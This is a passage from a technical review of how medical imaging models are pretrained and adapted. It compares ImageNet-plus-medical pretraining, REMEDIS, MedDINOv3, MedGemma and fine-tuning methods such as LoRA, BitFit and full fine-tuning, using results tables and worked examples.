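| ResNet-152, twice as wide | 66.4% | 66.4% | 68.3% | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.769 |

Adding the medical stage after ImageNet pretraining raised skin accuracy by 0.9 to 3.0 points, but added only 0.1 to 0.4 points on X-rays. The supply of new images may explain the difference. The second stage for skin used 454,295 images, far more than the 15,340 labelled training cases could provide, while the one for X-rays used only images from the CheXpert training set and so added no new patients. Azizi and colleagues expected a larger collection of unlabelled X-rays to help more, but did not test one.

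Their main result is a 6.7-point gain on skin images over ImageNet weights learned from labels, from 63.4% to 70.0%. The basic medical stage contributed 1.9 points, less than a third of the gain. Switching to self-supervised learning on ImageNet contributed 3.0. The remaining 1.7 came from longer pretraining, larger batches and a new way of forming matching pairs from different photographs of the same patient.

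A network pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, with no medical stage, reached 68.5% on skin and 0.772 on X-rays. The best three-stage models reached 70.0% and 0.773. For X-rays, a second round of pretraining on medical images helped about as much as using a larger collection of photographs, although the ImageNet-21k network was also bigger, with 382 million weights against 233 million.

### Larger gains at new hospitals

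The same group at Google then built REMEDIS, which starts from weights learned on JFT's 300 million labelled web images and adds a round of pretraining on medical images. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) compares it with models fine-tuned directly from the JFT weights, which shows what the medical stage adds. Each cell gives the score without that stage, then with it. Skin scores are the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the model's top three, and the rest are AUCs.

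| Task | In-distribution | New setting, no retraining | Gain in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.923 → 0.926 | 0.755 → 0.763 | 0.8 points |
| Macular oedema, retinal photographs | 0.891 → 0.902 | 0.718 → 0.731 | 1.3 points |
| Chest X-rays, five conditions | 0.816 → 0.833 | 0.785 → 0.798 | 1.3 points |
| Cancer in lymph node slides | 0.916 → 0.954 | 0.791 → 0.876 | 8.5 points |
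| Survival, bowel cancer slides | 0.699 → 0.748 | 0.664 → 0.712 | 4.8 points |
| Breast cancer, mammograms | 0.869 → 0.870 | 0.711 → 0.725 | 1.4 points |

The medical stage helped most on tissue slides, where features learned from photographs are weakest. That stage used 50 million patches from 29,018 slides covering 32 studies of different cancers. On four of the six tasks, the gain was larger in the new setting than on familiar data. The lymph node test was especially demanding because it changed both the hospital and the disease, from breast cancer to bowel cancer. The survival test was less demanding because its slides came from the same Austrian institution as the training slides, only from later years.

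REMEDIS also needed fewer labels when the researchers retrained the models at the new site. Across the six tasks, it matched the baseline's best score using about 1% to 33% of the site's labelled data. On chest X-rays, it needed 1,179 labelled examples to reach the lower end of clinicians' performance. The JFT model without a medical stage needed 2,630, and an ImageNet model needed 11,959. These figures come from simulations on existing data and exclude the work of collecting and cleaning the unlabelled images.

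### Are the photographs still needed?

REMEDIS shows the value of adding medical images to photographs. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues tested whether the photographs still contribute by comparing two-round pretraining with medical pretraining from random weights. They used ResNet-50 with labels in both rounds, and the second round used one of two X-ray collections, ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert. Scores are AUC for the first four rows and Dice for the rest, all out of 100.

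| Target task | X-ray source | ImageNet only | X-rays only | ImageNet, then X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chest findings | CheXpert | 81.70 | 81.99 | 82.25 |
| 5 chest findings | ChestX-ray14 | 87.10 | 87.40 | 87.09 |
| Tuberculosis | ChestX-ray14 | 95.62 | 96.32 | 98.47 |
| Tuberculosis | CheXpert | 95.62 | 97.07 | 97.33 |
| Pneumothorax outlines | ChestX-ray14 | 67.93 | 68.92 | 69.52 |
| Pneumothorax outlines | CheXpert | 67.93 | 69.30 | 69.36 |
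| Lung outlines | ChestX-ray14 | 98.19 | 98.18 | 98.27 |
| Lung outlines | CheXpert | 98.19 | 98.25 | 98.31 |

The second round added 1.7 to 2.9 points on tuberculosis and about 1.5 on outlining pneumothorax, but nothing on the five chest findings. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to dataset size. The second round used about 75,000 X-rays, and a model fine-tuned on the roughly 200,000 labelled X-rays in the target dataset for the five findings has little left to learn from a smaller set.

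Starting from ImageNet instead of random weights made less difference once the network had trained on X-rays. It added 2.2 points in one of the eight tuberculosis comparisons, added 0.6 or less in six, and slightly lowered the score in the other. In the 2021 experiments by Azizi and colleagues, ImageNet also made little difference on X-rays, but on skin photographs it raised the scores of the two large networks by 0.7 and 1.9 points. It didn't help the smallest network. This pattern makes sense because skin photographs look much more like ImageNet images than X-rays do, but two tasks aren't enough to establish it.

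None of these comparisons equalises total compute. Azizi and colleagues allowed both starting points up to 150,000 steps of medical pretraining on skin images, but the ImageNet weights had already received a whole round of training. A comparison at equal compute would give the random start a longer medical stage, and could favour medical images alone. In the experiments by Krones, for example, a small transformer with long pretraining on X-rays alone beat the same network with ImageNet weights. That result leaves open whether ImageNet followed by X-rays would have done better still.

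*General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that teams with enough good images pretrain their own model. Its fetal ultrasound model, UltraDINO, beat general models trained on far larger collections of photographs. This result supports the medical stage of pretraining, but not the choice of starting weights.

Most teams can download the general weights and run only the medical stage, so a comparison at equal total compute doesn't reflect their practical choice. The medical stage can still take a lot of compute. Azizi and colleagues needed about 12 hours on 64 cores of Google's specialised chips for 100 passes with an ordinary ResNet-50. Newer methods aim to reduce this. *ADAPT* (Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu, 2026) adapted a transformer to 121,000 skin images on a single graphics processor. It compares fewer crops of each image, and its pretraining took a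 third as long as DINOv3's.

### MedDINOv3 and CT scans

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MEDDINOV3*, applied the recipe to outlining organs and tumours. They started from the medium DINOv3, whose unadapted features had trailed specialised networks on many outlining tasks, and continued its pretraining on CT-3M, a collection of 3.87 million CT slices from 16 public datasets. The medical pretraining had three parts:

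1. For 100,000 updates, a student network matched a teacher's features for the whole image and for hidden patches.
2. For 10,000 updates, they added Gram anchoring, which preserves how similar the patches of an image are to one another.
3. For a final 10,000 updates, they used larger images.

With 512 slices per update, this amounts to about 16 passes through the collection.

Gram anchoring is a defence against a form of forgetting. As training continues, a network can improve its summary of the whole image while its features for individual patches get worse. If X holds one feature vector of length 1 per patch, the table X·Xᵀ gives the similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is the squared difference between the student's table and that of an earlier version of the model,

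L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖².

If the similarity between a liver patch and a spleen patch was 0.2 in the earlier model and is now 0.6 in the student, the pair adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the loss. The factor of 2 is there because each pair appears twice in the table. The earlier model was saved 20,000 updates into the CT training, so the method protects what the model knew at that point, not everything it had learned from photographs.

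After fine-tuning, the team compared MedDINOv3 with nnU-Net. Edge scores measure how closely the two outlines' surfaces agree.

| Dataset | Scans in total | Dice, nnU-Net | Dice, MedDINOv3 | Edge score, nnU-Net | Edge score, MedDINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS22, abdominal organs | 360 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| BTCV, abdominal organs | 50 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| KiTS23, kidneys and tumours | 489 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
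| LiTS, livers and tumours | 131 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

MedDINOv3 was clearly ahead on the two organ datasets and about level on the two tumour datasets, where its Dice score on kidneys was slightly higher but its edges were less accurate. The team ran only one of the usual five folds, so each result comes from a fifth of the scans, or about ten patients for BTCV, where the lead was largest.

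Their step-by-step results on AMOS22 show where the lead came from:

| Step | Dice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer from random weights | 78.4 | |
| Start from DINOv3 weights | 81.4 | +3.0 |
| Pass features from several layers to the decoder | 83.5 | +2.1 |
| Enlarge images from 640 to 896 pixels | 85.5 | +2.1 |
| Pretrain on CT | 86.6 | +1.1 |
| Add Gram anchoring | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Pretrain on larger CT images | 87.4 | +0.8 |

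The model had already passed nnU-Net's 84.8 before any pretraining on CT slices. The CT stages together added 1.9 points, less than the 4.2 from changes to the decoder and image size. Gram anchoring made no difference, apparently because the patch features had not deteriorated much in the first place.

These results don't show that MedDINOv3 would work better at a new hospital. CT-3M includes images from all four test datasets, so pretraining may have included the test scans, without their outlines. Li and colleagues also describe the experiment as a comparison of two-dimensional methods, so we don't know how MedDINOv3 would compare with the three-dimensional version of nnU-Net, which processes whole volumes. They did not pretrain the same transformer on CT-3M from random weights, so the 3.0-point gain from DINOv3 might be smaller after training on millions of CT slices.

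### MedSigLIP, MedGemma and general abilities

Forgetting matters most for a model that has to do more than one job. MedGemma, a Google model that answers questions about medical images and text, builds on the general model Gemma 3. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) first took Gemma 3's image encoder, SigLIP, which has 400 million weights, and trained it further on medical images with captions or labels to produce MedSigLIP. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the medical data as about 32.6 million tissue patches and 635,000 other images.

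To limit forgetting, they kept SigLIP's original web images in the mixture and gave the medical ones a weight of 2%. They monitored accuracy on ImageNet and on four kinds of medical image. If the model began to overfit one medical dataset, they showed it fewer of those images in the next run. If it was still improving on a dataset at the end, they doubled that dataset's share. They then retrained the language model to work with the new encoder, with medical data making up about 12% of the training mixture.

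The table compares the two versions with 4 billion weights, neither fine-tuned for the individual tasks. X-ray scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

| Images | Same source used in training? | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | No | 32.6 | 48.1 |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | No | 32.0 | 50.1 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | Yes | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| Tissue patches | Yes | 37.1 | 69.8 |
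| Skin conditions | Yes | 52.5 | 71.8 |
| Diabetic retinopathy grades | Yes | 14.4 | 64.9 |

The gains are much larger than those from REMEDIS, but they measure something different. Gemma 3 answered without any task-specific training, and on retinopathy it scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five grades. Much of MedGemma's lead on retinopathy probably comes from training on that task. The 15- and 18-point gains on X-rays from unfamiliar sources are better evidence of wider improvement. On skin images, the much larger general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.0%, well above MedGemma.

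Fine-tuning both MedGemma and Gemma 3 is a fairer test of the medical stages. Sellergren and colleagues did this on new datasets of pneumothorax X-rays, tissue patches and skin lesions. MedGemma generally did better, most clearly with only 10% of the training data. On pneumothorax, Gemma 3 gave every image the more common label, though better tuning might have prevented this, since both models used the same fixed learning rate. MedGemma needed fine-tuning too. In the 2025 report, fine-tuning raised its F1-score on the new tissue dataset from 32.8 to 94.5, still below the 97.3 published for a specialist pathology model.

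MedSigLIP shows a similar pattern when used alone. With a linear probe, its AUC was 0.881 for 79 skin conditions, against 0.843 for Google's specialist skin model, but on tissue images it averaged 0.878, against 0.897 for a specialist model. Neither comparison includes SigLIP as it was before the medical pretraining. The closest comparison is Li and colleagues' test of eight models on chest X-rays, where fine-tuning removed most of MedSigLIP's lead over the general model SigLIP2.

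The small MedGemma's general abilities declined slightly. Its score fell from 43.6 to 39.1 on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but rose from 54.5 to 55.5 on a multilingual test. On MMMU, which combines images and text, it fell from 48.8 to 47.3, but with 900 questions that difference could be due to chance. The larger text-only version fell from 67.5 to 60.2 on MMLU Pro. It had skipped both stages of image training, so its loss must come from the later training on medical text. The small model also went through that later stage, so its losses may not come from the images either. The scores are consistent with replay having worked, but measuring how much it helped would require a version trained without the original images.

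Google's later version, MedGemma 1.5, uses the same 400-million-weight encoder and adds whole tissue slides and three-dimensional CT and MRI scans to the training data (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

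## How much of the pretrained model should be retrained?

Retraining less than 3% of a pretrained model often works as well on clinical images as retraining all of it. Training only a new output layer usually does worse, although it can do better on unfamiliar images if the pretrained features already suit the task. Researchers disagree about whether the best method depends mainly on the number of labelled images or on the kind of image.

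### From a linear probe to full fine-tuning

Most layers of a transformer compute W·x + b, where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases, one for each output. The methods differ in which of these numbers they change. A linear probe changes none of them and trains only a new output layer. BitFit also trains the biases. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin tables:

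W′ = W + s·B·A.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The scaling factor s is fixed. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and bias.

With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (0.1, 0.3), the rows of their product are (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). One row is always a multiple of the other, so LoRA can't change the rows of W independently. A higher rank allows more independent changes.

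Many layers of DINOv2-Small, the general model that Kutlusan and Li adapted, have 384 inputs and 384 outputs, so W has 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights. At rank 4, LoRA trains 4 × (384 + 384) = 3,072 numbers per layer, about 2% as many as W has. Kutlusan and Li applied it to two such layers in each of the model's 12 blocks and trained 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 numbers this way, plus 385 in their output layer. After training, a developer can add LoRA's correction to W once, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

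*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Image Analysis* (Dutt, Ericsson and colleagues, 2023) explains that LoRA relies on the assumption that a new task needs only a low-rank change to the model's weights. Kutlusan and Li tested this assumption by fully fine-tuning DINOv2 on polyps and then keeping only the 32 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The Dice score fell by at most 0.007 on any test set.

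LoRA saves much more disk space than graphics memory or training time. Teuber, Archit and Pape (2025), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Segment Anything Model for Biomedical Imaging*, found that fine-tuning the smallest version of that model took 51.2 gigabytes of graphics memory with LoRA and 52.1 without it, and each update took the same time. Freezing the whole image encoder reduced the memory to 35.5 gigabytes. LoRA probably saves so little memory because backpropagation has to pass through the frozen weights to reach LoRA's corrections in the early layers, so the computer must still store most intermediate results. A hospital with ten tasks saves disk space because it can keep one copy of the model and ten small sets of corrections.

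### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

Changing more weights helps a model fit images from the training hospital, but it can make the model worse elsewhere. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained why with a network of two linear layers. The early layer turns an input x into features B·x, and the output layer combines them using weights v, so the prediction is vᵀBx. For an image with the correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

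2(vᵀBx − y) · v · xᵀ.

Each update to B is therefore built from the training inputs. If the training images never vary in some direction, B still acts on that direction exactly as it did after pretraining. But v changes at the same time, and it affects the prediction in every direction.

Suppose each image consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs to be doubled. At the training hospital, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2, which gives the correct answer at every hospital. Full fine-tuning from an output weight of 0 changes both the output weight and the feature. With very small steps, it ends with an output weight of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.60x₁ + x₂. The model is right at the training hospital, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. For an image from another hospital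 with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, in networks of this kind, a linear probe does better than full fine-tuning out of distribution if the pretrained features are good enough and the new images vary in directions absent from the training data. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove the probe's advantage. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better in distribution, because it can correct them.

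Their remedy is to train the output layer alone first and then the whole network. In the example, the output weight would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began. The error would be zero, so the feature would not change. They proved that this works only for perfect features, but they also tested it on real images. The ten distribution shifts they used included sketches to photographs and satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe, but nothing medical. These are the average accuracies:

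| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe's 6.9-point lead over full fine-tuning out of distribution comes mostly from three of the ten shifts, where it led by 18 to 24 points. It led by less than 6 points on five others. Full fine-tuning did better on the remaining two, where the new images closely resembled the training ones.

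A 2026 test on children's X-rays by Inácio and colleagues supports the idea that full fine-tuning lowers performance only when the pretrained features are already good. Full fine-tuning lowered the AUC of the three medical models whose frozen features had worked well, though only by 0.004 to 0.032, and raised the AUC of the other five models.

Juodelyte and colleagues trained the output layer first in one of their two schedules, but they tested only on held-out images from the same datasets. Their results therefore don't show whether this order of training helps at a new hospital.

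### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy that a team can apply after fine-tuning. It averages each weight of the pretrained model, θ₀, with the same weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

If a weight was 0.20 after pretraining and 0.30 after fine-tuning, blending the two with α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues found that such blends stay accurate, as Neyshabur and colleagues had found for blends of two fine-tuned models.

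The main tests of the method used CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning, by matching them to captions. On six distribution shifts involving satellite images, wildlife, small photographs and video frames, averaging with α = 0.5 raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

They also found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings could greatly affect accuracy on shifted images, and that in-distribution accuracy did not show which settings were best. A higher learning rate, for example, could improve in-distribution accuracy while making the model much worse on other images. Kutlusan and Li saw a milder version of this on medical images. In five of their six searches, the settings that did best on validation images were not the best on at least one test set, but the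 differences were mostly too small to matter.

A hospital could apply averaging directly to a medical model trained on captions, such as BiomedCLIP. DINOv2 has no output layer for clinical labels, so a team would first have to train one as a linear probe. The team would also need some labelled images from another hospital to check whether α = 0.5 suits its task.

A model that stays closer to its pretrained features does not always generalise better. Kutlusan and Li measured similarity with CKA and found that LoRA changed DINOv2's features more than full fine-tuning did in every block, on both polyp and skin images, but LoRA's Dice scores on external polyp images were at least as high. Their full fine-tuning used very low learning rates in the early layers, which kept those layers close to their starting state.

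### How much adaptation did each kind of image need?

Kutlusan and Li adapted the same DINOv2 model in seven ways for each kind of image. The table gives the mean Dice score on CVC-ColonDB and ETIS, the two polyp sets from outside the training sources.

| Method | Parameters trained | Share of full fine-tuning | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 385 | 0.002% | 0.541 |
| BitFit | 51,841 | 0.24% | 0.704 |
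| LoRA, rank 4 | 74,113 | 0.34% | 0.699 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 147,841 | 0.67% | 0.706 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 295,297 | 1.34% | 0.703 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 590,209 | 2.68% | 0.734 |
| Full fine-tuning | 22,056,961 | 100% | 0.722 |

BitFit scored 0.162 above the lowest score, while the highest score was 0.193 above it. On the two external breast ultrasound datasets, BitFit beat the frozen model by 0.124 and 0.079, and rank-32 LoRA by 0.020 and 0.040. On skin images, BitFit and rank-32 LoRA scored within 0.008 of each other. Kutlusan and Li tuned BitFit's learning rate for each kind of image but did not do this for LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the comparison favours BitFit. The frozen model might also have done better with a more capable output module.

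The most reliable comparison is between LoRA at rank 32 and full fine-tuning on polyps, because Kutlusan and Li ran each method three times. LoRA's mean Dice score was higher on all five test sets, by 0.001 to 0.013, and the difference was statistically significant on three. But LoRA was less precise on the outside test sets, where it marked more of the healthy tissue around each polyp. Full fine-tuning had looked clearly worse in an earlier run that used a single learning rate for the whole encoder and only 15 passes. Kutlusan and Li attribute that result to the poor settings, and poor settings could equally distort other comparisons.

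After 20 passes through the training data in the rank experiments, ranks above 4 gave no improvement on skin images, while results on breast ultrasound improved up to rank 16 and those on polyp images were still improving at rank 32. Kutlusan and Li conclude that the necessary amount of adaptation depends on the kind of image. In support, they note that BitFit fell clearly behind LoRA only on polyp images.

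Part of this pattern came from training speed. Doubling the training to 40 passes shrank rank 16's lead over rank 4 from 0.030 to 0.001 on one outside breast set and from 0.023 to 0.014 on the other. On CVC-ColonDB, however, rank 32's lead over rank 4 grew from 0.046 to 0.055.

The polyp result may be largely due to one lucky random seed. The rank-32 model scored 0.770 on CVC-ColonDB after 20 passes with the seed used for the rank experiments. Its average over three seeds was 0.740, so the other two runs averaged about 0.725, almost the same as the single rank-4 run at 0.724. The DINOv2 model that beat the U-Nets on this test set used the same seed, so its lead may also be partly luck.

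The choice of rank could change which method performed better. On two of the three skin datasets, full fine-tuning was significantly better than LoRA at rank 8. At rank 32, LoRA was significantly better on one of those two, and there was no significant difference on the other. These comparisons averaged three runs, so they also cast some doubt on the finding that skin needs only rank 4.

More capacity did not always help at new hospitals. On breast ultrasound, raising the rank from 4 to 32 improved the in-distribution score by 0.046 but changed the scores on both outside sets by less than 0.005. A team choosing between these ranks on its own images would have picked 32, with almost no gain elsewhere.

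### Does the number of labels determine the best method?

Dutt and colleagues argue that partial fine-tuning helps most when labels are scarce and the model is large. They fine-tuned transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k to classify skin lesions, using between 75 and 7,511 images. With the medium-sized ViT-Base, full fine-tuning did best on the full dataset, the methods did about equally well on half of it, and LoRA and BitFit beat full fine-tuning on less than half. With the larger ViT-Large, LoRA already beat full fine-tuning at 80% of the data, but BitFit did so only below 20%.

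They also compared the methods on five complete datasets of 584 to 20,412 images. These are the mean F1-scores:

| Network | Linear probe | BitFit | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| ViT-Large | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ViT-Huge | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

With ViT-Base, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.12 on the smallest dataset and was 0.01 behind on the largest, which fits the paper's argument. But its advantage was 0.06 on 9,852 glaucoma images and only 0.02 on 5,809 skin photographs, so dataset size was not the only influence. Full fine-tuning of ViT-Huge scored 0.74 on the skin lesions, compared with 0.91 for ViT-Base. Unsuitable training settings may therefore explain part of LoRA's larger advantage on the biggest model.

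For convolutional networks, Dutt and colleagues got the best results with a method that multiplies each feature by one trainable number and adds a second. It trained about 60,600 parameters of a ResNet-50 and reached a mean F1-score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for full fine-tuning and 0.72 for a linear probe.

Teuber and colleagues found no such advantage with few labels. They compared nine partial methods with full fine-tuning on the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and on MedicoSAM, a version of SAM trained further on medical images. A user shows these models what to outline by clicking a point or drawing a box. The table gives mean Dice scores over six medical datasets. In every case, they trained the model's output parts.

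| Starting model and prompt | Encoder frozen | Biases only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, point | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.673 | 0.723 |
| SAM, box | 0.791 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.830 |
| MedicoSAM, point | 0.583 | 0.643 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| MedicoSAM, box | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.813 |

Full fine-tuning did best when the only prompt was a point, which gave the model less information about what to segment. Freezing the encoder also reduced performance less with MedicoSAM than with SAM, perhaps because MedicoSAM's features had already adapted to medical images.

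In a separate test, Teuber and colleagues trained on a single microscopy image and validated on another. Full fine-tuning still matched the partial methods, and it beat them on the images least like the pretraining data. This is weaker evidence against Dutt and colleagues than it seems, because one microscopy image can contain many outlined cells, while an image in a classification dataset has only one label. The test also included no medical scans.

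In an experiment by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, LoRA was slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty, which runs counter to Dutt and colleagues' findings. Phuntsho and colleagues, who describe the experiment in their review, conclude that the medical studies differ too much in models, labels and tests to rank the methods in general.

Kutlusan and Li agree with Teuber and colleagues because BitFit outperformed LoRA on breast ultrasound, matched it on skin images and did worse on one polyp dataset. But the breast training set was also the smallest, so a shortage of labels could explain BitFit's success there. Kutlusan and Li used only one training-set size for each kind of image in these experiments, and they acknowledge that they did not test the effect of size.

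To settle the dispute, an experiment would need to vary the number of labels separately for each kind of image, tune every method equally, repeat each run with several seeds and test the models at other hospitals. It should also include models pretrained on medical data, since nearly all the evidence from Kutlusan and Li and from Dutt and colleagues comes from models pretrained on photographs.
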